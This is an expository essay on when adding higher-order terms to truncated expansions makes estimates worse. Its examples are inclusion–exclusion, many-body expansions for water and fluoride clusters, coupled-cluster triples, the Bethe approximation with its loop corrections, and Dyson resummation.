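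Cumulants appear when the quantity is the logarithm of the average of exp(sX + tY). The pair correction is

log E[exp(sX + tY)] − log E[exp(sX)] − log E[exp(tY)] = st Cov(X, Y) + terms with higher powers of s and t

If X and Y are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so the correction is zero. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, every correction for a group larger than a pair is zero, which leaves only the covariance term. Covariance propagation therefore amounts to a cluster expansion cut off after pairs.

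### Rare events and inclusion–exclusion

Suppose there are three million independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so that on average three of them happen. The chance that none happens is 0.999999 to the power of three million, which is about e⁻³, or 0.050.

Inclusion–exclusion reaches the same number by adding and subtracting. It starts from 1 and subtracts the probabilities of all the events, which sum to 3. This subtracts twice any outcome in which two events happen, so the next step adds back the probability of each pair happening together. There are about 4.5 trillion pairs, each with a probability of one in a trillion, so this adds 4.5. The groups of k events contribute 3ᵏ/k! in total, with a sign that alternates as k increases.

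| Largest group included | Contribution | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 2.05 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 2.5 | 2.45 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −2 | 2.05 |
| 4 | +3.375 | 1.375 | 1.33 |
| 5 | −2.025 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| 6 | +1.013 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Subtracting the single events more than doubles the error, and adding the pairs increases it further. The sum has to include groups of up to five before it is more accurate than the starting guess of 1, which uses no information about the events. Unlike the coin-toss series at large t, this series always converges, and including groups of up to ten gives 0.053. However, its largest terms come from groups about as big as the expected count. With an expected count of 30, the largest terms are close to 800 billion, while the true answer is about one in ten trillion. Subtracting the single events improves on the starting guess only if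 the expected count is below about 1.59.

Multiplying the individual probabilities gives the right answer immediately, although it uses the same information as the estimate of −2. The two methods differ in what they assume about the groups they leave out. Inclusion–exclusion cut off after single events treats the probability that two events happen together as zero. But the pairs have a total probability of 4.5, and the single-event probabilities were enough to predict it. Multiplication treats the pairs as independent. In terms of a cluster expansion, it expands the logarithm of the probability that nothing happens. The pair correction for two rare events is then close to

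P(both) − P(first) × P(second)

which is zero for independent events, and so are all the later corrections.

Expanding the logarithm can still fail when events depend strongly on each other. Suppose the three million events come in 750,000 groups of four, and the events in a group always happen together. Three events still happen on average, but the chance of none is now e^−0.75, or 0.472. For each group, the four single terms, six pairs, four triples and one quadruple contribute −4, +6, −4 and +1 times the group's probability. The estimated logarithm is therefore −3 with single events, 1.5 after adding pairs, −1.5 after adding triples and −0.75 after adding quadruples, which gives probabilities of 0.050, 4.48, 0.223 and 0.472. Although each pair correction is correct, adding them all moves the estimate from 0.050 to 4.48, which can't be a probability, because the groups are larger than the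 cut-off.

### The Bonferroni inequalities

Inclusion–exclusion has one advantage over the other expansions so far, which is that the sign of its error is known in advance. Take an outcome in which m events happen, with m at least 1. A sum cut off at groups of size k should count this outcome zero times, but it counts it

1 − m + C(m, 2) − … ± C(m, k) = (−1)ᵏ C(m − 1, k)

times, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. If four events happen and the sum stops at pairs, the count is 1 − 4 + 6 = 3. The count is never negative when k is even and never positive when k is odd. Sums that stop at an even size are therefore never below the true probability, and sums that stop at an odd size are never above it. These are the Bonferroni inequalities, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni. They hold for any events, whether or not they are independent.

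The true value therefore always lies between two consecutive sums, and the error is never larger than the first term left out. With an expected count of 0.1, stopping at single events gives a lower bound of 0.9 and including pairs gives an upper bound of 0.905, so the answer is known to within half a percentage point. With an expected count of 3, the same two bounds are −2 and 2.5, which don't narrow down a probability at all. The upper bound first falls below 1 when groups of six are included, and the lower bound first rises above 0 with groups of nine.

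In the many-body expansion of an energy, corrections can have either sign, so the true energy may not lie between the last two estimates, even if the estimates have been alternating around some value.

### Water clusters that got worse after three bodies

Chemists use the many-body expansion because accurate quantum calculations require steeply more computation as the molecule gets larger. A calculation on 57 water molecules can be replaced by many separate calculations on single molecules, pairs and triples. Early studies of two to four water molecules found that three-body corrections made up about 10 percent of the interaction energy and that four-body corrections were negligible. Work on clusters of six gave similar results. Most simulation models built on the expansion therefore include terms only up to three or sometimes four bodies.

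*An Accurate Description of Water Using the Many-Body Expansion and Perturbation Theory* (Ouyang, 2016) reports tests of this on clusters of up to 57 molecules. The results first appeared in 2014 in *Trouble with the Many-Body Expansion*, written with Cvitkovic and Bettens. Ouyang used Hartree–Fock theory, a mean-field method that treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others, and compared each truncated expansion with a direct calculation on the whole cluster. The errors below are in thousandths of a hartree, the atomic unit of energy. One thousandth is about 0.63 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and chemists usually aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol.

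| Water molecules | Two-body | Three-body | Four-body | Five-body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −9.8 | −0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | −23.2 | −1.4 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 16 | −37.0 | −0.63 | 2.9 | −5.2 |
| 20 | −46.8 | −0.74 | 4.2 | −8.1 |
| 57 | −97.1 | −5.4 | 27.3 | not calculated |

For clusters of six molecules, adding the four-body terms reduced the error to almost nothing, and it stayed tiny with the five-body terms. For clusters of 20, the four-body terms made the error almost six times as large, and the five-body terms nearly doubled it, to about 5 kcal/mol. The four-body error per molecule also rose with cluster size, from 0.06 at 8 molecules to 0.21 at 20 and 0.48 at 57, so the expansion was less accurate for the large systems it is meant to handle. Clusters of 20 cut from a simulation of liquid water had smaller errors, but these also grew as terms were added, from 0.7 at three bodies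 to 1.7 at four and 2.9 at five.

A researcher who checked the first three orders for 20 molecules would have seen the error fall from 46.8 to 0.74 and concluded that the expansion had converged. Further checks also take a lot of computation because there are so many groups. With 57 molecules there are 395,010 groups of four and about 4.2 million groups of five, which is why the last entry is missing.

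### Borrowed basis functions

Ouyang first suspected that the expansion failed to capture induction, the way molecules distort each other's electron clouds. If so, the error should have grown as the calculations made the molecules more easily distorted, but it did not. The errors were large only with certain basis sets.

A basis set is a fixed list of mathematical functions, centred on the atoms, from which a program builds the electrons' wavefunctions. With a short list, the program describes a molecule poorly and overestimates its energy. If other molecules are present, the program can use their functions too, and the energy comes out lower even when nothing physical has changed. Chemists call this the basis set superposition effect. Diffuse functions, which spread far from their atoms, increase the effect because they reach more of the neighbours.

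A many-body expansion calculates the energy of each small group of molecules with a different set of basis functions. A molecule's energy therefore differs depending on whether it is calculated alone or in a group of three, and the expansion counts the difference as a real interaction.

Ouyang tested this explanation in several ways:

- Ouyang repeated the calculations with every function in the cluster available to every group, which removes the mismatch. For 10 molecules, the four-body error fell from 1.09 to −0.02 and the five-body error from −1.10 to −0.01.
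- Ouyang calculated a single molecule with only the functions of its nine neighbours added, and no actual neighbours. With diffuse functions, the program used functions from all nine.
- When Ouyang moved the molecules apart, the oscillations faded, and the superposition effect shrank exponentially with distance.

Later in the thesis, Ouyang traced most of the high-order error to the energies of the single molecules. A simplified calculation shows how an error in these energies can behave like the sum for rare events. Suppose a molecule's energy is too high by one unit when calculated alone, and adding each neighbour's functions removes a fifth of the remaining error. With 15 neighbours the remaining error is 0.8¹⁵, or 0.035. This is also the chance that none of 15 independent events happens if each has a probability of one fifth, so the expected count is again 3. A many-body expansion that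 includes at most one neighbour at a time estimates the remaining error as −2. Including up to two neighbours at a time gives 2.2, up to three gives −1.4, and up to four gives 0.74.

Real neighbours differ in how much they contribute, so the actual numbers differ from the model's. But the model may also explain why the error per molecule grew. In a larger cluster, more neighbours lie within reach of the diffuse functions, so the equivalent expected count is higher and the terms keep growing up to a higher order.

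Ouyang's explanation for the alternating signs is similar. Each new order subtracts the energies of smaller groups and adds back those subtracted too often, so an error in a small group's energy changes sign from one order to the next. For 16 molecules, the five-body estimate is the total energy of all groups of five, minus 11 times the total for groups of four, plus 66 times the total for groups of three, minus 286 times the total for pairs, plus 1,001 times the total for single molecules. These large terms cancel almost completely if the energies are consistent with one another, but errors from even slight inconsistencies don't cancel.

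### A correction for nearby molecules only

Giving every group all the cluster's functions solves the problem but loses most of the savings in computation. Ouyang therefore tried adding only the functions from molecules within a fixed distance of each group. The table gives the errors for one cluster of 16 molecules, with a basis set that contains diffuse functions.

| Functions available to each group | Three-body | Four-body | Five-body |
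|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | −4.8 | 4.6 | −5.6 |
| Its own and those within 3 Å | −28.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Its own and those within 4 Å | −46.8 | 85.8 | −108.3 |
| Its own and those within 5 Å | −34.6 | 87.9 | −161.9 |
| All functions in the cluster | −1.2 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The complete correction reduced the five-body error about a hundredfold. The partial correction with a 5 Å limit made the error almost 30 times larger than it was with no correction, and a wider limit was worse than a narrow one. According to Ouyang, a slight change in distance can add a whole molecule's functions to a group or remove them, and the resulting jumps in energy are large compared with the errors that matter. Ouyang expected a long enough limit to work, but thought a better basis set would take less computation by then.

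Two other remedies had mixed results. The first calculated each interaction with a single set of functions, that of the group concerned. This stopped the oscillation, but the expansion settled on an energy wrong by 6.3 thousandths of a hartree, because the terms of different orders no longer cancelled. The second surrounded each group with electric charges that represented the remaining molecules. It cut the five-body error from 5.6 to 2.1 but did not stop the oscillation.

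Ouyang recommended a large basis set, in which describing a molecule depends little on its neighbours' functions. With such a set, the four-body error for a different cluster of 16 fell to less than 0.01, although a five-body error of 0.66 remained. Liu and Herbert (2017), in *Understanding the many-body expansion for large systems. III*, also found that the expansion converges faster when corrected for the superposition effect.

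### Fluoride in water

A larger basis set does not help if the method gives inconsistent energies for groups of different sizes. Broderick and Herbert (2024), in *Delocalization error poisons the density-functional many-body expansion*, found such a case in density functional theory (DFT), the most widely used method in computational chemistry. DFT calculates the energy from the density of the electrons, using an approximate formula for part of their interaction. With most of these formulas, an electron partly repels itself, and this self-interaction error favours spreading charge out too far.

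Broderick and Herbert studied ten clusters of one fluoride ion and 15 water molecules, and estimated how strongly the water binds the ion. With Hartree–Fock theory, which has no self-interaction error, the expansion converged, and with the largest basis set the five-body terms were negligible. With PBE, a common DFT formula, the estimates swung more widely at each order up to the sixth, and larger basis sets made little difference. The PBE four-body terms that included the fluoride added up to −115.9 kcal/mol and the five-body terms to +193.0, while the terms with only water added up to −4.0 and +1.8.

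The average five-body correction was a little over half the size of the average four-body correction, but the ion belongs to three times as many groups of five (1,365) as groups of four (455), so the total grew by a factor of 1.7. The expansion can converge only if the average term shrinks faster than the number of groups grows.

Whether adding higher-order terms improves the estimate depends on the size of the cluster. With up to eight water molecules, each added order from two-body to five-body terms reduced the PBE error. In larger clusters, the four-body estimate was worse than the three-body estimate, and with 16 water molecules, the two-body estimate had the smallest error per molecule. Earlier studies of ions used only one or two water molecules, so they could not have detected this problem. The estimates also diverged for a sodium ion in 14 water molecules with every DFT formula tested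 on it. For water without an ion, they oscillated only slightly.

Broderick and Herbert explain that the fluoride's extra charge can spread only over the molecules present in each calculation, so adding a molecule lowers the energy even if it is too far away to interact. The size of this spurious drop depends on which molecules are present, much as it does when a water molecule uses other molecules' basis functions. The two effects also reinforce each other. With a small basis set, giving every group the whole cluster's basis functions made the Hartree–Fock expansion converge by the fourth order, but the PBE errors were still about 20 kcal/mol at the third and fifth orders.

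Some DFT formulas reduce the self-interaction error by replacing part of the approximate interaction with the exact exchange energy used in Hartree–Fock theory. With 20 percent exact exchange the expansion still diverged, with 50 percent it appeared to converge, and with 100 percent the oscillations disappeared. Several newer formulas with at most 25 percent failed. One of them, SCAN, still failed when applied to electron densities taken from Hartree–Fock theory, and surrounding each group with an insulating medium did not fix it either.

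Broderick and Herbert got better results by leaving terms out. They used a fast approximate method to estimate each three-body correction, dropped those below a threshold, and built the four-body groups from the rest. With Hartree–Fock theory, the error was smallest when they dropped nothing, as expected. With PBE, dropping more groups greatly reduced the error. The first 250 or so groups improved the PBE estimate, and every further batch made it worse. Broderick and Herbert think a few important groups describe the water around the ion, and the errors of the many small ones then build up. They say that nobody has yet found a clear rule for where to stop.

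Judging an expansion by how well it fits small systems is therefore risky. Zulueta and Keith (2025) point out in *A focus on delocalization error poisoning the density-functional many-body expansion* that researchers train force fields and machine-learning models on DFT energies of small groups and then use them in large simulations. A model could fit its training data well and still contain errors that grow with the size of the simulation. Some existing models for water and ions do give reasonable results. Broderick and Herbert attribute this to the models stopping at three-body terms, using a classical formula for the rest, and ignoring distant groups.

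### Triples without quadruples

Coupled-cluster theory applies the same kind of expansion to the electrons in a molecule. It starts from a Hartree–Fock wavefunction and applies the exponential of a sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, where Tₖ describes k electrons changing their states together. As with the rare events, the exponential automatically includes independent combinations, such as two separate pairs. CCSD stops at pairs, CCSDT adds triples in full, and CCSDTQ adds quadruples. CCSD(T) estimates the effect of the triples in a single step, which takes less computation than CCSDT.

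Teke, Melekamburath and colleagues (2024), in *"Best" iterative coupled-cluster triples model*, compared these methods on the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms. After extrapolation to an infinitely large basis set, the mean absolute error was 1.07 kilojoules per mole for CCSD(T) and 2.00 for CCSDT. Treating the triples in full nearly doubled the average error, although the largest single error fell from 6.64 to 4.13. With a small basis set, CCSDT had the lower average error, 2.00 against 2.58 for CCSD(T). A likely reason for the reversal, given in *W3 theory*, is that the difference between the two treatments of triples usually changes sign as the basis set grows. The size of CCSD(T)'s advantage is uncertain because the reference energies include an estimate of the quadruples calculated only with a small basis set.

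CCSD(T) does well because two of its omissions offset each other. According to *W4 theory for computational thermochemistry*, the part of the triples that CCSD(T) misses generally lowers the energy needed to split a molecule, while the quadruples raise it. Adding only the missing part of the triples removes one error and leaves the other with nothing to offset it. Teke and colleagues also tested 3CC, which deletes selected terms from the CCSDT equations but stays exact for three electrons. Its mean error was 0.52 and its largest 1.44, making it the most accurate of the three methods.

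The cancellation is weaker between stacked flat molecules. In *Post-CCSD(T) corrections in the S66 noncovalent interactions benchmark*, Semidalas, Boese and Martin (2024) calculated both corrections for two stacked benzene molecules with a small basis set. The rest of the triples weakened the binding by 0.206 kcal/mol and the quadruples strengthened it by 0.121. CCSD(T) therefore overestimated the binding by 0.085, and CCSDT underestimated it by 0.121. CCSD(T) was still closer to their best estimate, but by a much smaller factor than in the average over small molecules.

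## The Bethe approximation on graphs with loops

In 1935 the physicist Hans Bethe proposed an approximation for magnets that keeps the correlations between neighbouring atoms and ignores those among larger groups. Researchers now use it to decode error-correcting codes and interpret images. It refines mean-field theory by including pair correlations, but it can be less accurate than mean-field theory with as few as three variables, a case small enough to solve by hand.

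### Two estimates of log Z

The model has n variables s₁, …, sₙ, each equal to +1 or −1. Some pairs have a coupling Jᵢⱼ, and the probability of a configuration is exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)/Z. A positive coupling makes the two variables more likely to agree, and a negative one makes them less likely to. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ) over all 2ⁿ configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its logarithm is useful because the derivative of log Z with respect to Jᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ. With 50 variables the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, so physicists estimate log Z instead of computing it exactly.

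One way to do this starts from any trial distribution over the configurations. Add the trial distribution's average of Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ to its entropy. The result is never above log Z, and it equals log Z only if the trial distribution is the true one. The mean-field approximation tries only distributions in which the variables are independent. If variable i has mean mᵢ and entropy H(mᵢ), the mean-field estimate is the largest possible value of

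Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ + Σ H(mᵢ)

and it is always a lower bound on log Z.

The Bethe approximation also gives each coupled pair its own joint distribution, called a belief. If cᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ under that belief, the Bethe estimate is the largest possible value of

Σ Jᵢⱼcᵢⱼ + Σ H(mᵢ) − Σ Iᵢⱼ

where Iᵢⱼ is the mutual information of the pair, the amount by which correlation lowers its entropy. Beliefs that share a variable must give it the same mean. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, explain that the formula is exact when the graph of couplings has no loops, because the pair beliefs then determine the whole joint distribution. They also show that it underlies belief propagation, a widely used algorithm in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages about their likely values. If the messages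 settle, they settle at a point where the Bethe formula is stationary.

On a graph with loops, the Bethe estimate may be above or below log Z. It is never below the mean-field estimate, because the Bethe optimization still allows independent beliefs, which have no mutual information. Adding pair correlations therefore raises an estimate that was too low. By the condition for a helpful term, this reduces the error unless the increase is more than twice the mean-field error.

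### A triangle in which every pair prefers to disagree

Take three variables and give every pair the same coupling J. Since the product of two variables is +1 or −1,

exp(Jss′) = cosh J (1 + ss′ tanh J)

Z is the sum over eight configurations of three such factors multiplied together. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, and most of them cancel in the sum because they contain some variable only once. Two terms survive: the number 1, and the product of all three pairs, in which each variable appears twice. The result is

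log Z = 3 log 2 + 3 log cosh J + log(1 + tanh³J)

Direct counting gives the same answer. In two configurations all three variables agree, and in the other six exactly one pair agrees, so Z = 2e³ᴶ + 6e⁻ᴶ.

In the Bethe estimate, every variable has mean zero, and each pair contributes the maximum of Jc − I(c), which is log cosh J at c = tanh J. The estimate is therefore 3 log 2 + 3 log cosh J. This is the exact formula without its last term, which is the only term that involves the whole loop.

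The mean-field estimate is 3 log 2, or 2.08, for J between −1 and 0. When J is below −1, the best independent distribution gives one variable a mean of m, another a mean of −m and the third a mean of zero, where m = tanh(|J|m). The table shows the three values for negative J.

| J | Exact log Z | Mean-field | Bethe | Mean-field error | Bethe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.34 | 2.08 | 2.44 | −0.26 | +0.10 |
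| −1 | 2.80 | 2.08 | 3.38 | −0.72 | +0.58 |
| −1.2 | 2.99 | 2.13 | 3.86 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| −1.5 | 3.29 | 2.31 | 4.65 | −0.98 | +1.35 |
| −3 | 4.79 | 3.70 | 9.01 | −1.09 | +4.22 |

The Bethe estimate is more accurate than the mean-field estimate when the coupling is weaker than about J = −1.20, and less accurate when it is stronger.

As J becomes very negative, the exact log Z approaches |J| + log 6, because at most two of the three pairs can disagree. The mean-field estimate approaches |J| + log 2, because it sets two variables to opposite values and leaves the third free. Its error never exceeds log 3, or about 1.10. The Bethe estimate approaches 3|J|, as if all three pairs could disagree at once, so its error grows without limit.

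At J = −3, the Bethe belief for each pair has a correlation of −0.995. Each belief is a valid distribution, and the three agree on the variables they share because they all give every variable a mean of zero. But they are not realizable, meaning that no joint distribution has all three as its pairwise marginals. In any configuration at most two of the three pairs disagree, so the three correlations must add up to at least −1, and if they are equal, each must be at least −1/3.

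The Bethe beliefs violate this limit when J is below about −0.35. Yedidia and colleagues give an example equivalent to J = −0.69, in which the beliefs have correlations of −0.6. At that coupling the Bethe estimate is too high by 0.24, while the mean-field estimate is too low by 0.43. The refined estimate can therefore be more accurate even when its beliefs are unrealizable.

The error is much smaller for longer loops. For a single loop of n variables, the Bethe approximation omits the term log(1 + tanhⁿJ). At J = −0.5, the error is 0.10 for a loop of three, 0.02 for a loop of five and 0.001 for a loop of nine. This helps explain why belief propagation often works well on graphs that contain only long loops.

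### When the couplings all favour agreement

Making J positive changes the sign of the missing term, and the three values then stay in order:

| J | Mean-field | Bethe | Exact log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.44 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 3.38 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 9.01 | 9.69 |

Ruozzi (2012) proved in *The Bethe Partition Function of Log-supermodular Graphical Models* that, on a graph of any shape, the Bethe estimate is never above the exact value if every variable has two values and every coupling favours agreement. The mean-field estimate is never above the Bethe estimate, so refining mean-field to Bethe can't make the estimate of log Z worse. The theorem also covers some models in which more than two variables interact at once, and it allows each variable its own preference for +1 or −1.

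The proof takes k copies of the graph and rewires the links between them so that each copy of a variable is linked to one copy of each of its original neighbours. Pascal Vontobel had shown earlier that the Bethe value of Z is the limit, as k grows, of the k-th root of the average Z over all such rewirings. Ruozzi proved that when all couplings favour agreement, no rewired graph has a larger Z than k separate copies of the original.

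Two copies of the triangle show why the sign of J matters. Rewiring them gives either two separate triangles or one hexagon. After dividing by the common factor (2 cosh J)⁶, Z is (1 + tanh³J)² for the two triangles and 1 + tanh⁶J for the hexagon. The first value minus the second is 2 tanh³J, which has the same sign as J. In the disagreeing triangle, where J is negative, the hexagon therefore raises the average above the exact value.

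Some models with negative couplings also qualify. If every coupling on a square grid favours disagreement between neighbours, we can colour the grid like a chessboard and reverse the sign of every variable on a black square. All the couplings then favour agreement, and Z is unchanged. Ruozzi uses this step for any graph that splits into two groups with couplings only between the groups. It fails on the triangle because reversing a variable changes the sign of two couplings, so the number of negative couplings around the loop stays odd. Physicists call such a loop frustrated.

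The guarantee is useful because the exact value is generally too hard to compute, even for these models. According to *Beyond Log-Supermodularity* (2013), even approximating Z is intractable in general when the couplings favour agreement.

But the guarantee covers log Z, not the averages of individual variables. If five variables are all coupled to one another with J = 0.5, the mean-field estimate of log Z is 5.10, the Bethe estimate is 5.12 and the exact value is 5.80, in the guaranteed order. By symmetry, each variable is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but the best Bethe beliefs favor the same value for every variable, each with probability 0.96.

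### Correcting one of two approximations

*Understanding the Bethe Approximation* (Weller, Tang and colleagues, 2014) traces the errors to two simplifications. The Bethe formula approximates the entropy, and the search for the best beliefs includes some that no joint distribution can produce. The paper tests what happens when the search excludes those beliefs but the entropy formula stays the same.

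In the disagreeing triangle, the restriction is a great improvement. It holds each correlation at −1/3, and at J = −3 the estimate becomes

3 log 2 + 3(1 − I(−1/3)) = 4.91

The exact value is 4.79, so the error falls from 4.22 to 0.12.

The same restriction causes an error in another triangle that Weller and colleagues examined. Variable A has a strong coupling of 2.5 (a weight of 10 in their notation) to both B and C, and the coupling between B and C varies. When that coupling is close to zero, the graph is almost a chain, and the Bethe estimate of log Z, 5.71, is almost exactly right. However, the belief for B and C makes them nearly independent, although both almost always agree with A and their true correlation is 0.97. The three beliefs are therefore unrealizable even when all the couplings favour agreement.

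Restricting the search forces B and C to be correlated. In the limit of zero coupling, the best realizable beliefs give them a correlation of 0.79, which is much closer to the truth. But the entropy formula subtracts the mutual information of B and C separately, even though the links through A already account for it. The estimate of log Z therefore falls from an almost exact value to 5.22, which is 0.48 too low. According to Weller and colleagues, the two approximations act in opposite directions here, and the result is more accurate with both than with either alone.

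They then tested random models of ten variables with every pair coupled, averaging over 100 models at each coupling strength. When couplings of both signs were present, restricting the beliefs greatly improved the estimates of log Z, single variables and pairs. Requiring consistency only around loops worked almost as well as requiring full realizability. When all the couplings favoured agreement, the restriction made almost no difference, so the harm in the A, B and C triangle may be uncommon in random models.

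The experiments also compared the Bethe formula with the tree-reweighted approximation, which averages the entropies of loop-free subgraphs and always gives an upper bound on log Z. With couplings of both signs, the Bethe formula was consistently more accurate for log Z and for pairs of variables. For single variables at strong coupling, the tree-reweighted method was more accurate once the beliefs had to be consistent around loops.

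Weller and colleagues had no practical method guaranteed to find the best Bethe beliefs, so they used a fast search that can stop at a local optimum. They checked it against a slower, more reliable method on 20 models with five variables. The log Z values agreed well. The single-variable averages differed by less than 0.05 in 17 models, but by as much as 0.7 in one of the other three.

With couplings that favour agreement, the Bethe estimates of single variables fail suddenly as the couplings grow. If there are no individual preferences, the couplings are all equal and each variable has d neighbours, Weller and colleagues show that beliefs with mean zero stop being the optimum when J exceeds

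½ log(d/(d − 2))

The threshold is 0.55 for four fully connected variables, 0.35 for five and 0.13 for ten. Above it, the Bethe formula pushes every variable towards one value, as in the example with five variables. The entropy formula causes this, so restricting the beliefs doesn't help. In these experiments the error in log Z stayed below log 2 on average, so a good estimate of log Z can accompany very poor estimates of the variables.

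*On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation* (2024) reports the same pattern on other graphs. The errors rise steeply once the interactions pass a critical strength, then level off at a high value. The rise is sharper when all couplings favour agreement, but it also appears when their signs are random.

### Which larger clusters help

The next step is to include beliefs for larger groups of variables, which Yedidia and colleagues call regions. A single region containing all three variables makes the estimate exact for the triangle. On bigger graphs the regions overlap, so each one has a counting number that corrects for the overlaps. The largest regions have a counting number of 1. Every smaller region's counting number is 1 minus the sum of the counting numbers of the regions that contain it. The estimate is the sum of the regions' contributions, each multiplied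 by its counting number.

A simple example is a 3 × 3 grid divided into its four 2 × 2 squares. Each square has a counting number of 1. Each of the four inner links belongs to two squares, so its counting number is 1 − 2 = −1. The central variable belongs to four squares and four inner links, so its counting number is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1. Each variable and each coupling now counts exactly once in total. Yedidia and colleagues call an approximation with this property valid.

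Validity ensures that the average of the coupling terms is exact if the beliefs are exact, but it doesn't ensure the same for the entropy. Yedidia and colleagues therefore also require that the entropy formula reach its maximum when every belief is uniform, and they call approximations that meet this requirement maxent-normal. Otherwise the estimate is wrong even for variables with no couplings. The Bethe approximation is always maxent-normal because its entropy formula subtracts mutual information, which is never negative. The division of a grid into squares is maxent-normal too.

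Including every triple of N variables can fail it. Suppose the beliefs are those of a distribution in which all the variables are +1 or all are −1, with equal probability. The entropy of every single variable, pair and triple is then log 2, as is the true entropy of the whole. The entropy formula multiplies log 2 by the sum of the counting numbers, which depends on the largest groups it includes:

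| Number of variables | Single variables | Up to pairs (Bethe) | Up to triples | True multiple of log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | −9 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | −35 | 85 | 1 |

These swings come from cutting off a cluster expansion of the entropy at small groups. The error with triples is the harmful one because the estimate is a maximum over beliefs. With ten variables and no couplings, log Z is exactly 10 log 2, or 6.9, and the mean-field and Bethe estimates both give that value. When all triples are included, the estimate is at least 85 log 2, or 58.9. Yedidia and colleagues show that this failure occurs for every N of 6 or more. They also note that other researchers had found poor results with triples in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of disordered magnets in which every pair has a random coupling.

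They recommend maxent-normal regions that contain at least the shortest loops in the graph, but describe the best choice of regions as an open problem.

The algorithm in *On the Choice of Regions for Generalized Belief Propagation* (Welling, 2012) starts from the Bethe approximation and adds one region at a time. The candidates are short loops, since these cause most of the Bethe error. At each step, the algorithm adds the loop that would change the estimate most. It calculates this change with little computation by holding the messages from the rest of the graph fixed. The method assumes that adding a region improves the approximation, but Welling points out that this can fail when the couplings are very strong or when a dense graph makes the counting numbers large.

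Welling tested the algorithm on a sparse grid, where added regions were expected to help, and on a dense graph, where they might not. He measured the average error in the probabilities of single variables. The couplings were random but all favoured agreement. On an 8 × 8 grid, the algorithm added the same squares as a procedure that used the exact answers to pick the most helpful square at each step. It did much better than adding squares at random, which did better than always adding the square with the smallest effect.

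On seven fully connected variables, the algorithm added triangles from the 35 available. After about 12, its results began to differ from those of the procedure that used the exact answers. After about 30, that procedure was doing worse than adding triangles at random, and even worse than always adding the triangle with the smallest effect. Choosing the most helpful triangle at each step had added strongly coupled triangles early, when adding weakly coupled ones would have led to a better approximation later.

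The error on this graph fell by about a factor of ten at some points. Welling considered this of little practical value because someone without the exact answers couldn't tell when to stop. Yedidia and colleagues' counterexample also applies to seven variables with all 35 triangles. Using all the triangles gives the counterexample's beliefs an entropy of 21 log 2, although seven variables can't have more than 7 log 2.

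### The loop series

Adding the missing terms directly is another way to improve the Bethe estimate. Chertkov and Chernyak, in *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs*, proved that the exact Z can be written as

Z = Z₀ (1 + r₁ + r₂ + …)

where Z₀ is the Bethe value and each r belongs to one generalized loop, a set of links with no loose ends. A generalized loop may branch. Each r is a product of quantities calculated from the Bethe beliefs, and the series has a finite number of terms. In the triangle there is one loop, and r is tanh³J.

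When every variable has mean zero, only loops in which each variable has an even number of links contribute. For four fully connected variables with equal couplings, these are four triangles and three loops of length four, so

Z = 16 cosh⁶J (1 + 4 tanh³J + 3 tanh⁴J)

The table shows what happens as the terms are added, starting from the Bethe solution with all means zero.

| J | Bethe value of Z | With the triangles | With the loops of four (exact) |
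|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.9 | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| −0.5 | 32.9 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| −1 | 216.0 | −165.7 | 52.3 |

With J = 0.5, every term is positive, so each addition brings the estimate closer to the exact value. With J = −0.5, adding the triangles makes the estimate overshoot but still nearly halves the error. With J = −1, adding them increases the error and makes the estimate of Z negative, even though Z is a sum of positive numbers.

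By the rule for omitted terms, adding the triangles makes the estimate of Z less accurate when the loops of four cancel more than half of the triangles' contribution. This happens when tanh J is below −2/3, or J below about −0.80. The estimate with the triangles is already negative when J is below about −0.74. For J between about −0.80 and −0.74, adding the triangles brings the estimate closer to the true Z, but the estimate is negative and so has no real logarithm.

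We can rarely include the whole series. Ten fully connected variables have about 69 billion sets of links in which every variable has an even number of links, while Z is a sum of only 1,024 terms. We therefore usually have to include some loops and drop the others, as a list of covariances does.

A rule for choosing terms would be easier to find if they shrank in a known order, as the corrections in a random network do with its width. According to *Loop expansion around the Bethe approximation through the $M$-layer construction* (2017), the Bethe approximation has no small parameter to order its corrections in many interesting problems. The paper creates one by making M copies of the lattice and rewiring the links between them, much as in Ruozzi's proof. The Bethe approximation becomes exact as M grows, and the corrections can be arranged in powers of 1/M. But the original lattice has M =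 1, where every power of 1/M equals 1, so this ordering alone can't guarantee that adding a correction will improve the approximation.

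## Partial corrections in the theory of interacting particles

Many problems about interacting particles also lack a small parameter to rank the corrections. Physicists usually write the quantity they want as a series in powers of the interaction strength. The number of terms grows quickly with each power, so they track them with Feynman diagrams. In a diagram, a line stands for a particle moving from one place to another, and a link between lines stands for one interaction. Fixed rules turn each diagram into an integral, and the full set of diagrams gives every term of the series.

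Nobody can evaluate all of them, so physicists often pick one infinite family of diagrams and add it up exactly. This is called resummation. Suppose a particle crosses a region with amplitude g, a number whose squared size gives a probability. On the way it may also meet a disturbance of strength s, any number of times. These diagrams form a chain:

G = g + gsg + gsgsg + …

The terms after the first g add up to gs times the whole series, so G = g + gsG, which gives G = g/(1 − gs). This is the simplest form of Dyson's equation. If gs is 0.5, G is 2g. If gs is −4, the terms are g, −4g, 16g, −64g and so on. Stopping the series at any point doesn't give a useful answer, but the equation still gives g/5.

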